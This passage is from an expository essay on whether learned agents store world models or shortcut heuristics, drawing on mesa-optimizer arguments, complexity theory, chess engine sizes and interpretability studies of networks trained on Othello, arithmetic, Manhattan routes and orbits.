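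The optical rule assumes a continuous view of the ball, fairly clean observations and a fielder who is fast enough. It also can't easily be used in a search, which requires predicting what the fielder will see next. The angle alone isn't enough for that, because two balls can appear at the same angle at one moment and then move differently.

Höfer and colleagues also trained a policy without giving it a model or a rule. It received images 18 pixels wide, and training adjusted one weight for each pixel. The best version used 36 weights, applied to changes in the image at the current moment and near the start of the flight. It missed by about 3 centimetres on average, and its outputs agreed with one of the optical rules 89% of the time. Ordinary trial-and-error training can therefore find a heuristic of this kind, at least without heavy noise. However, every throw came from the same side, and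 the policy didn't work for throws from the other side.

### Walking without looking

A policy can also rely on the world without observing it at all. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, made simulated robots walk, hop and swim by moving their joints in fixed rhythms. The target position of each joint follows a sine wave,

target = a · sin(θ + φ) + b,

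where a is the size of the movement, b its midpoint and φ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed in half of the cycle and at another speed in the other half, and all the joints share these two speeds. None of this depends on what the robot is doing, so a program could calculate every target before the robot starts.

The method needs about a dozen adjustable numbers. For the swimmer, which has two joints, a short program uses only a frequency of 0.62 cycles per second and a timing difference of 0.95 of a cycle. The neural networks in the comparison had far more parameters, on average 800 times as many with a training algorithm called PPO and 27,000 times as many with one called SAC. The oscillators performed about as well as PPO overall. Their average scores against SAC and an older algorithm, DDPG, were:

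| Simulated robot | SAC | DDPG | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 265 | 1,235 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,538 | 11,267 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,240 | 1,241 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 25 | 356 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 563 | 1,508 |

The oscillators beat SAC only on the swimmer, so the parameter counts are for policies that behave differently. SAC's networks may need some of their extra parameters to perform as well as they do. Parameter count also overstates a network's description length if the network can be compressed.

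SAC's policy was faster than the oscillators in simulation but slower on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. The policy reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the robot, because its commands were too jerky. The oscillators reached 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the robot. Raffin and colleagues deliberately did not use the usual methods for preparing a trained policy for real hardware, so this result doesn't show that networks generally fail on real robots.

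The oscillators contain no description of the robot's weight, its springs or the ground, although their settings suit all three. The physical interaction between the body and the ground produces much of the movement. The system still receives some feedback, through a simple controller beneath the oscillators that measures each joint's position and speed and sets the force that moves it towards its target. Raffin and colleagues treat this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

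Noise and broken sensors had no effect on the oscillators, but random pushes made them perform worse. The oscillators can't detect a fall, recover from one, or follow a changing goal, because those abilities require feedback.

### Facts that an agent can't sense in time

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. In Richens and colleagues' summary, he claimed that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that keep sensing and acting, without explicit representations of the world. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied that some tasks depend on things that are absent or still in the future.

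The examples above support both of them. Fielders don't need most facts about a ball's flight while they can see it, but they need some when they turn away. More generally, an agent can often observe its current state before it acts, but it can observe an action's result only afterwards, whereas a world model predicts that result beforehand.

The wall-follower avoids this problem by trying a passage and coming back if it is a dead end. This works because a mistake only wastes time. If every dead end had a trapdoor, an agent that could see only the walls of its own cell could not tell a safe turning from a fatal one, and following the wall would often kill it. A policy that reliably reached the exit from any cell would have to store which turnings were safe, so it would need much of the storage that a map requires.

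### Learning the model at run time

Hubinger and colleagues point out that a learned searcher can also be much simpler if it can work out the important features of its environment at run time. In their example, a system receives a maze and has to output a path through it. Training that favours short programs might produce a procedure for solving any maze, even if the system trained on only one long maze.

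That system receives the maze as an input, but an agent could also make its own map. Suppose it follows the wall through the whole maze, ignores the gap and records every wall it sees. After at most 798 moves, it has a complete map and can search that map for the shortest route to any destination. Its program needs the wall-following rule, some code for recording walls and the roughly 2,000-bit search procedure, but no facts about this maze.

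The wall-follower and the mapping agent both start without the map, so the mapping agent's program is longer only by its code for mapping and planning. This differs from the cancellation argument, in which both programs contain the environment's regularities. The comparison also depends on when one measures the program, because after the tour the mapping agent's memory holds about 620 bits that weren't in its initial policy.

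The wall-follower is still the shorter program, even for other destinations, if it can recognise them when it arrives. But it may need hundreds of moves on every trip, while the mapping agent has to make the full tour only once. In a maze of 200 by 200 cells, that tour could take almost 80,000 moves, though it keeps tens of thousands of bits out of the program.

Learning at run time also changes the earlier calculation about varied environments, in which a searcher needed c bits of domain knowledge for each kind of situation. If the searcher can learn that knowledge while acting, training has to provide only one general method of learning it. The number of bits training must provide per kind of situation then shrinks as the number of kinds grows.

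Learning about the environment while acting can replace stored knowledge only if the agent learns quickly enough. Höfer and colleagues suggest that a predictive catcher could estimate air resistance during the flight, so it would not need to store the right value beforehand, although this might require a lot of computation. A fielder has only a few seconds to make the estimate, and a catcher who must react within a fraction of a second must already have most of the relevant facts.

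## Heuristics that store consequences worked out in advance

An agent that has to act quickly may also lack the time to work out what its facts imply. In the 20 by 20 maze, the map-searcher may have to mark all 400 cells before it takes a step, while the all-destinations table gives the same step in one look-up. The table needs about 317,000 extra bits, all of which can be derived from the map. If an environment has short rules whose consequences take long to work out, a policy that answers quickly may have to store many of those consequences, which can make it far longer than a program that searches.

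### Three lengths for one chess player

This difference was central to a discussion of the proposal to measure a policy's complexity given the environment, K(π|D). One commenter described an imaginary chess system modelled on AlphaZero. Its test for checkmate takes 100 bytes of machine code, its training program takes 50,000 bytes, and its trained network has a billion parameters, which take a billion bytes. The commenter asked which number measured the complexity of the trained player.

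The 100 bytes cover only the goal. Both people in the exchange agreed that a player using minimax, which works through the complete tree of moves and replies, is hardly more complicated than its goal if the rules are not counted. The 50,000 bytes are roughly an upper limit on the player's description length, because a program could regenerate the network by repeating the training. The player has to keep the full billion bytes in storage during a game.

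The commenter guessed that the proposal's author would choose 50,000 bytes, since description length ignores how long a program runs. The commenter then dropped the objection, which was about the algorithms that operate while an agent acts. The commenter said that searchers learn from less data and are generally simpler than policies that go straight from observation to action, but are slower at run time.

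Counting computing time as well as program length, as Levin's measure does, would not change the answer. The measure adds one bit each time the running time doubles. A year of training on a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second takes about 3 × 10²² operations, which adds only 75 bits to the 400,000 bits of training code. The player needs the billion-byte network when a deadline, such as a few seconds per move, leaves no time to repeat the training.

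### Compact environments without compact policies

A small, fast program that plays perfect chess may exist, but complexity theorists have constructed other environments in which, under widely accepted assumptions, no good policy is both small and fast. They measure a policy by the size of the smallest circuit of logic gates that computes it. Any program with a time limit has an equivalent circuit, with the program's data wired in, whose size depends on the running time and the amount of data. So if a policy needs an enormous circuit, every program for it must run for a very long time or store a great deal of data.

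*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proves a result of this kind. In its environments, the state is a list of bits, and each bit's next value depends on only a few of the current bits. The world model is therefore short even though the number of states is enormous.

The construction uses an Arthur–Merlin game, a conversation between two players about whether some statement is true. Arthur can toss coins but has little computing time. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that the statement is true. If it is true, Merlin has a strategy that always convinces Arthur, and if it is false, every strategy almost always fails. Such games can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation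 takes an extremely long time.

Allender and colleagues turned the conversation into an environment. The state is the full contents of Arthur's memory, and the agent plays Merlin, sending one bit at a time. The environment tosses Arthur's coins, does his calculations and gives a reward only if he ends up convinced.

If a small circuit were a good policy for this environment, someone could put it in Merlin's place, run the conversation many times and check whether Arthur was ever convinced. A small circuit could carry out this whole procedure and so answer the original question. If this worked for every such environment, all problems in PSPACE would have small circuits, which few researchers believe.

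The proof also covers policies that are far from optimal. For any polynomial limits on the circuit's size and on how far it may fall short of the best possible reward, the family contains infinitely many environments where no circuit meets both limits. A stronger assumption extends the result to policies that earn only an exponentially small fraction of that reward. Liberatore independently reached a similar result, but *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) reports that the proof by Allender and colleagues covers approximately optimal policies, which Liberatore's proofs did not.

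*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) describes a simpler environment, in which the agent sees a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. It can give up at once for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one at a time and receive 1 if they make the formula true and 0 otherwise. The rules are easy to compute, because each action changes only one variable and a counter. But the best first action depends on whether any setting makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. If a program could always make this choice quickly, P would equal NP.

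These theorems don't favour search when both programs have the same deadline. A searcher that finished quickly would also amount to a small circuit, so it would fail too. With 100 variables, a searcher that tried every setting would have to check about 10³⁰ of them. Given enough time, it would find the answer, and "try every setting" is a very short program, so the policy has a short description. A program for the policy becomes impractically long only when it has to store enough results to answer quickly.

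### Policies that are long only for some networks

A policy can also need a lot of storage because neural networks represent it inefficiently. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment whose state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step, the first digit after the point disappears and the others move one place to the left. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the first digit was 1 and 0 otherwise. For a small deduction from its reward, it can also add 1 in the Hth place, where H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to it.

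If the digit arriving in the Hth place is 0, adding 1 changes it to 1, which will earn a reward when it reaches the front. The optimal policy is therefore to add 1 whenever digit H + 1 of the current state is 0. That digit alternates between 0 and 1 as the state increases from 0 to 1, so a graph of the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces. For H = 20, this is about two million, while the graph of each action's effect on the state has at most three.

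Dong and colleagues studied networks of ReLU units, a common type whose output is made of straight-line pieces. They proved that if the number of layers is fixed, the number of units needed to earn even 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with H. An ordinary program could store the same policy in one line, "read digit H + 1", and apply it immediately. A policy's length can therefore depend greatly on the language used to express it, and the proof doesn't show that every fast policy for this environment is long.

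It also quantifies the trade-off between storage and search. If the agent looks k steps ahead and then uses a stored function to estimate the reward from there on, a function with 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces is enough for optimal play. Each extra step of look-ahead halves this number but doubles the time needed to try every sequence of actions. For H = 10, 2,048 pieces are enough without look-ahead, 256 with three steps, and two with ten.

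To check that such cases were not unusual, Dong and colleagues generated random environments in which each action's effect had at most four pieces, and looked ten steps ahead. Among 1,000 fully random environments, 8.6% had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they generated environments with a method designed to make the effects fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

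In one of these environments, the optimal policy had 765 pieces. A standard learning algorithm without planning did not come close to the best possible reward, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million attempts, but a planner that looked three steps ahead with a learned model did. Dong and colleagues also searched simulated humanoid robots, a robot hand turning a cube and several other benchmarks, but found no realistic task whose optimal values were too complex for a sufficiently large network to represent.

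### Values that a policy doesn't need

Some results concern the value of a state, which can be much harder to compute than the right action. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example with a row of n bits. Each action flips two bits, and the agent earns a reward when all of them are 0. It can succeed only if the number of 1s is even at the start, because flipping two bits never changes whether that number is even or odd.

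The value therefore reveals whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute this, by a classic theorem. Such circuits can compute the environment's rules with a moderate number.

But a good policy doesn't have to compute whether the goal is reachable. It can flip the first and last 1s until none are left, and if the number of 1s is odd, no policy can succeed. A small circuit with a fixed number of layers can find those two bits. An agent that stored the value of every state would store consequences that its behaviour doesn't require.

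Feng and Zhong prove a similar separation with an environment that contains a logic circuit. At each step, the agent picks a gate, and the environment computes that gate's output if its inputs are already known. The agent earns a reward if the circuit's final output is 1. Picking any gate whose inputs are known is a simple and optimal policy, because the environment does the calculation. Predicting the reward beforehand requires evaluating the whole circuit, and researchers believe that using many processors at once can't make this much faster.

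Feng and Zhong also object that the gap Zhu and colleagues found is small. It disappears if the circuits may contain gates that output whichever value most of their inputs have, and ordinary neural networks with a fixed number of layers can simulate those gates. Zhu and colleagues do have some experimental support from five simulated robot tasks, in which they trained small networks to reproduce the environment's transitions, its rewards and the values learned by a SAC agent. The networks' errors were consistently largest for the values, but those values may have contained errors because they came from a trained agent.

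Feng and Zhong suggest that models are generally the easiest to represent, followed by policies and then values. This order holds in the environments they constructed, but not everywhere. In the unstructured world with 100 states, for example, the model took about 111,000 bits and the optimal policy only 200. Dong and colleagues also point out that an environment's rules can be more complex than its values if much of the state never affects the reward. The later paper *On The Limited Representational Power Of Value Functions* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2024) shows that values can leave out information about an environment's transitions, although in several of its case studies nothing is lost.

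### Chess programs by size and strength

Chess allows a comparison between real programs. Its short rules allow a vast number of possible games, and players have limited time. Minimax would play perfectly with unlimited time, but no computer could search the complete game tree. Practical programs search part of the tree and estimate the value of the positions where they stop.

A chess engine can work with very little stored information. *Sameshi* (datavorous_) describes a 1.95-kilobyte engine that looks five moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and judges positions only by the pieces left on the board. It achieved a rating of about 1170 in 240 games against various settings of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. The games left out castling and pawn promotion. Even this engine stores some consequences of the rules of chess, since the values it gives to the pieces follow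 from them.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) has run contests for engines of at most 4,096 bytes. The two best entrants, Ice4 and 4ku, had ratings above 3000, according to Chessdom's *Tiniest of engines produce a 3000 ELO+ show at TCEC 4k*. Ice4 later won another of these contests with 43.5 points from 48 games and no losses, and Chessdom's *Ice4 is the strongest 4k chess engine* gives its rating as 3041. Banks's *124th Amateur Series Division 11* covers a 2026 amateur tournament in which two 4-kilobyte engines led their division after 40 rounds.

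Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to play chess without explicit search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The network learned to predict the estimates from the position and the move.

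During a game, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the highest-scoring one. This is a borderline case of a heuristic policy, because the program compares predicted chances of winning but never works out the positions that the moves lead to. The network solved 95.4% of a test set of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of the positions in the set appeared in its training data, so it isn't a lookup table.

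Ratings from different sources are hard to compare, because a chess rating predicts results only against opponents in the same pool. On the website Lichess, this network had a rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs. Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on one of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). On another list, for games with shuffled starting positions, CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103. The rating of 4ku 2.0 in the table below comes from Masaitis's *4ku 3.0*.

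| Program | Size | Explicit search | Rating | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sameshi | 1.95 KB | Yes | About 1170 | Stockfish at various settings, simplified rules |
| 4ku 2.0 | At most 4 KB | Yes | 2692 | CCRL |
| Ice4 | At most 4 KB | Yes | 3041 | TCEC |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 27.6 million parameters | No | 1992 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 27.6 million parameters | Yes | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |
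| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | Ruoss and colleagues' tournament |

At one byte per parameter, the largest network takes up about 66,000 times as much space as a 4-kilobyte engine. The ratings show that a few thousand bytes are enough for very strong play if the program can search. None of the ratings comes from games between the network and the engine, so they don't show which would win.

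Those few thousand bytes contain the rules of chess, the search procedure and everything the engine knows about good positions. The world model must therefore take less than 4 kilobytes, so whether its length cancels barely affects a comparison with a network of 270 million parameters. In the formula from the chain rule, nearly all of the difference comes from s, the extra length of the heuristic program.

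The tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues is a fairer test of what search adds, because all the ratings come from the same pool. AlphaZero's rating was 478 points higher with search than with its value network alone, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 94% of the points. AlphaZero with search was also rated 171 points above their largest network, although it has only about a tenth as many parameters. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in other ways. For example, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it takes the earlier moves of the game as input, while their network takes only the current position.

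More storage partly made up for the lack of search. A network with 9 million parameters had a rating of 2025, one with 136 million had 2259, and the largest had 2299. The version of Stockfish that supplied the training data had a rating of 2711, 412 points above the largest network. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that increasing the size may not be enough to close the gap, and that a better design or better training may be necessary.

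Other networks play well without scoring each move separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero that chooses a move in a single pass. It plays at grandmaster level and won all five games against a human rated above 2100. The Leela team's *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position where a related network found the only move leading to a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break down. A fortress can hold for any number of moves, so a program that searches only a short way ahead can't confirm one by calculation alone.

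None of this proves that a strong player without search has to be large. Training may use far more parameters than the task requires. A network might also look ahead internally, in which case its parameters would not only store consequences.

### Endgame tables

Endgame tables are a much purer example of stored consequences. For every position with only a few pieces left, a table lists the result of perfect play and often how many moves it will take. A program builds the table backwards, much as the map-searcher marks cells in the maze. It marks every checkmate, then the positions where one move gives checkmate, then those where every move lets the opponent give checkmate, and continues until it can mark no more.

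One forum commenter estimated that chess endgame tables take up a few petabytes, while the programs that can generate them take up a few kilobytes. The tables are therefore roughly a trillion times as large as a program that contains the same information. Ordinary file compression could not close much of this gap, because it doesn't use the rules of chess.

A chess engine without endgame tables can have trouble with simple endings. A reader of Masaitis's announcement complained that 4ku sometimes failed to win with a king and queen against a lone king. That ending has at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 524,288 positions, counting whose turn it is. Checkmate never takes more than ten moves, so four bits per position are enough to record the number of moves to checkmate. The table would take 256 kilobytes before compression, which is 64 times the engine's 4-kilobyte size limit.

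The same forum commenter expected that a program would combine the two methods if it had to save both space and time. It would store a few megabytes of tables for the most common endings and use them to shorten the calculation of the others as they arose. Competitive engines already do something similar. CCRL's testers, for example, give engines tables for endings with up to five pieces, and the engines use search for the rest of the game.

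### Whether training favours the shorter program

The chess comparison shows that a searcher can be far shorter than a heuristic policy of similar strength. This matters for Hubinger and colleagues' argument about mesa-optimizers only if training favours short programs. Ivan Vendrov argues in his 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that training doesn't favour them strongly enough, because it has to work within a fixed amount of computation.

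Vendrov compares training with writing software. Programmers like short programs because they are easier to write and check, and computer time is often cheap. The shortest program for a task is usually some kind of search if there is no limit on running time. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Vendrov suggests that bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, although it is extremely slow.

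A neural network, by contrast, has a fixed amount of computation, memory and parameters. In Vendrov's illustration, it might have 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within those limits. Looking at many candidates would use computation that could have gone toward a better direct answer, and saving parameters brings no comparable benefit because the network has them either way.

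Vendrov lists some exceptions to the argument. Search might still be the fastest method for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes. Evolution also differs from ordinary training, because the limited size of a genome favours compact descriptions. And the argument applies only to search, so training might still produce systems that pursue goals in other ways, as a thermostat does.

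John Wentworth replied that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. A general search process takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution, and it need not examine many complete candidates. It can split the problem into parts, reuse earlier results, or ignore some constraints to find a useful rule of thumb. Vendrov answered that people solving problems this way may consider only a few dozen possibilities, and that some methods calculate the best answer without considering any alternatives. Vendrov would not call such methods search.

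This dispute is partly about the meaning of "search", but it also affects the argument about computation. A search that has to examine thousands of candidates fits badly into 50 steps, but it may fit quite well if good rules of thumb eliminate nearly all of them. Wentworth added that search is recursive. If a route from Los Angeles to Seattle passes through Sacramento, the procedure that plans the whole journey can also plan each part, so a network could store one procedure and reuse it.

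Vendrov accepted much of this, including that the existence of general methods for producing rules of thumb was a strong reason to expect something like A*, a search algorithm that uses estimates of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Vendrov thought the recursive structure was an even stronger reason, but only for networks that can run the same computation repeatedly. The transformers in use at the time could not do this within a single pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering is less limited, because it can make many passes and use its earlier results.

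Vendrov still rejected the claim that training favours short descriptions, and argued that it favours small weights. If large networks contained short programs, networks 10 to 100 times smaller should be able to replace them, but in practice performance dropped sharply after about a twofold reduction. The chess networks partly fit this pattern. Halving the size from 270 to 136 million parameters lowered the rating by only 40 points, but the 9-million-parameter network would be expected to score only about 17% against the largest network, which was 30 times its size.

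Another commenter replied that a network can have a lot of freedom in its weights without having individually removable parameters, so its size is a poor guide to the length of the program inside it. The commenter also had preliminary mathematics suggesting that small weights and simple programs might be linked. Vendrov said this would be a crux if it were true. Musat's 2026 theorem supports such a link, but only for looped networks with the smallest possible weights.

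## What trained networks turn out to store

Researchers can't tell what a network stores by counting its parameters, so they train networks in settings with known rules, such as board games, street maps and arithmetic, and check which of those rules the networks have learned.

### Three kinds of test

Probing means reading a fact from a network's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from those numbers, then tests it on new examples. Even a network with random weights preserves some information about its input, so the probe has to do better on the trained network than on a random one. If it does, the information is present, but the network may not use it.

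An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe detects. The researcher changes the network's internal activity so that the probe gives a different reading, then checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

Behavioural reconstruction infers a world model from a network's outputs without examining its internals, as Richens and colleagues' extraction program does. The questions put to the network have to be hard enough to require a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into the columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, although it contains no information about the board.

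### From a list of moves to a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played so far and learned to predict a legal next move. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the total, still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

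The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a weighted sum got at least 20% of squares wrong. More flexible probes got 1.7% wrong, compared with 26.2% when applied to a network with random weights. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a weighted sum is enough if the probe classes discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy.

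Li and colleagues also changed one square of the network's internal board in each of 1,000 positions that can arise in play and 1,000 that can't. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves in the altered position. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors in the possible positions and 0.06 in the impossible ones. Without the intervention, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves.

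A record of the board is not a world model in the narrow sense. It takes at most 102 bits, for 64 squares with three possible contents, and it adds nothing to the length of the policy because the network recomputes it in every game. But the network's input is only a list of squares, and computing the board from that list requires accounting for the discs that each move flips. The weights must therefore contain the effects of moves in some form, which is knowledge of the environment's dynamics.

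### Many partial rules

A later project examined how the same network stores that knowledge. One neuron in the second layer implements a local rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and later layers correct it when it is sometimes wrong.

The project found something similar for legal moves. A move is legal if it traps a line of opposing discs in at least one of eight directions. A program can check this with a short loop, but writing the rule out separately for every square, direction and length of line takes 1,036 patterns. Individual neurons in three layers detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the affected move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so other parts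 of the network must contribute too. The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the local rules.

If the local rules account for most of the network's performance, they contain roughly the same facts as the rules of Othello but at much greater length, mostly because they also store the rules' consequences. However, a commenter on the project doubted that a network of this design could store these facts much more compactly. A person following a game updates the previous board after each move, but the network can't, because it completes that board only in a late layer, where the earlier layers processing the next move can't use it. Local rules might therefore be close to the shortest program that the architecture allows.

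In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar collection of rules for arithmetic in four language models. They concentrated on Llama 3 8B and problems such as 226 − 68. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for good performance, and 91% of these neurons matched a simple pattern. One neuron raises the probability of every answer from 150 to 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. Others respond to patterns such as a number being even. Each neuron adds a little support to a set of answers, and the correct answer usually gets the most support.

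In a test of this, switching off all the neurons that matched one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, plenty of rules applied to the problem, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

Column addition requires only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it is always correct. The model's rules take longer to state but capture less about addition, since they still get some answers wrong. Part of the reason may be that Llama 3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which hides the digits. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models that read digits separately might work differently. The models also had to answer without writing out any steps.

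A network can also omit facts that its task doesn't require. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that were trained to predict Othello moves and then trained further to output the whole board. The boards they produced were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves.

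This is compatible with Li and colleagues' accurate probes. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1.7% per square would leave at least one wrong square on about two-thirds of boards. The loss matters to the cancellation argument only if a searcher would store the missing facts, and a program that searched for winning moves in Othello would need the exact board.

### A street map and a lost taxi

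Street routes are closer to the maze example. Vafa, Chen and colleagues mapped Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate networks on shortest paths, on shortest paths with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes between new pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

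The researchers then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place alike. Two rides that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination have exactly the same possible continuations, so the test scores a network from 0 to 1 on whether it accepts the same continuations after both. The researchers also forced some turns to imitate detours. The table includes results from a later study of the same networks.

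| | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same continuations after different routes (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns random | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns random | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns random | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections that a probe identifies reliably | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
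| Streets that a probe recovers | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much more accurate. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

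In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. Probes identified 99.6% of intersections at least nine times out of ten. When they changed the network's internal position to a different intersection, its next move was correct for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they inserted random intersections.

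They also tested the dynamics directly. They inserted an intersection into the network's activity, gave the network a move and recorded which intersections' signals grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A separate probe recovered the correct next intersection for 89.2% of moves. Most probing studies don't test for a world model in this narrow sense.

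According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network failed because it lost track of its position on a good map. Test routes had a median of 32 moves between origin and destination, whereas training rides started about nine moves from their goals. On long rides, the signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections interfered with it. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a difficult version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Position errors therefore explain part of the failure, but the network still failed on many detours.

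This is a reason for caution about behavioural reconstruction, which can't easily distinguish a bad map from bad use of a good one. It also makes the chain rule harder to apply to real agents. Errors in a network's behaviour may hide facts that its weights contain, and those facts would then count as unused model knowledge even though the network uses them at every turn.

The networks trained on shortest paths fit the theory in a different way. A policy that found the shortest route between every two intersections would reveal nearly every street, just as the all-destinations table reveals every wall. But these networks are competent on a narrower range of rides. When Beckmann and colleagues added some randomness to the shortest-path network's choice of turns on rides between randomly sampled places, it stayed on real streets only 71.7% of the time. It had learned to head towards the destination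 but had apparently learned little of the map.

The probes may have missed facts stored in another form. Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases for this network, perhaps partly because an average over rides counts busy intersections more often. Even so, the difference between the training sets is large. Random walks visit streets that efficient routes avoid, so a network has to learn more of the map to predict them. In Othello, likewise, a network trained on championship games failed immediately when Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves, but one trained on random games continued almost perfectly.

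### Orbits without a law of force

In their 2025 paper, Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law for every sample.

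Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the data was encoded. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates from simpler, one-planet simulations, and added noise to make the predictions more stable.

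What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. When a network was given only the last two, a probe could recover the force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. With 100 positions, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could recover the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998. The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

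The ellipse follows from the force law, so the network with the longer view stores a result, while the other stores something closer to the dynamics. Either is enough for a single planet. If a rocket fired its engine halfway round its orbit, the force law would still apply, but the old ellipse would no longer describe its path.

These results are consistent with the behaviour determining the law. A planet that follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and sweeps out equal areas in equal times, must accelerate towards the sun in proportion to 1/r², where r is its distance from the sun. With enough computation, accurate orbits therefore reveal how acceleration depends on distance, so K(M|π) for that part of the law is small. But the network can contain the equivalent of the law and still be unable to use it for a new task. Description length measures only whether the network contains the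 law, while the experiments by Vafa and colleagues measure whether it can use the law for a new task.

### Plans inside networks

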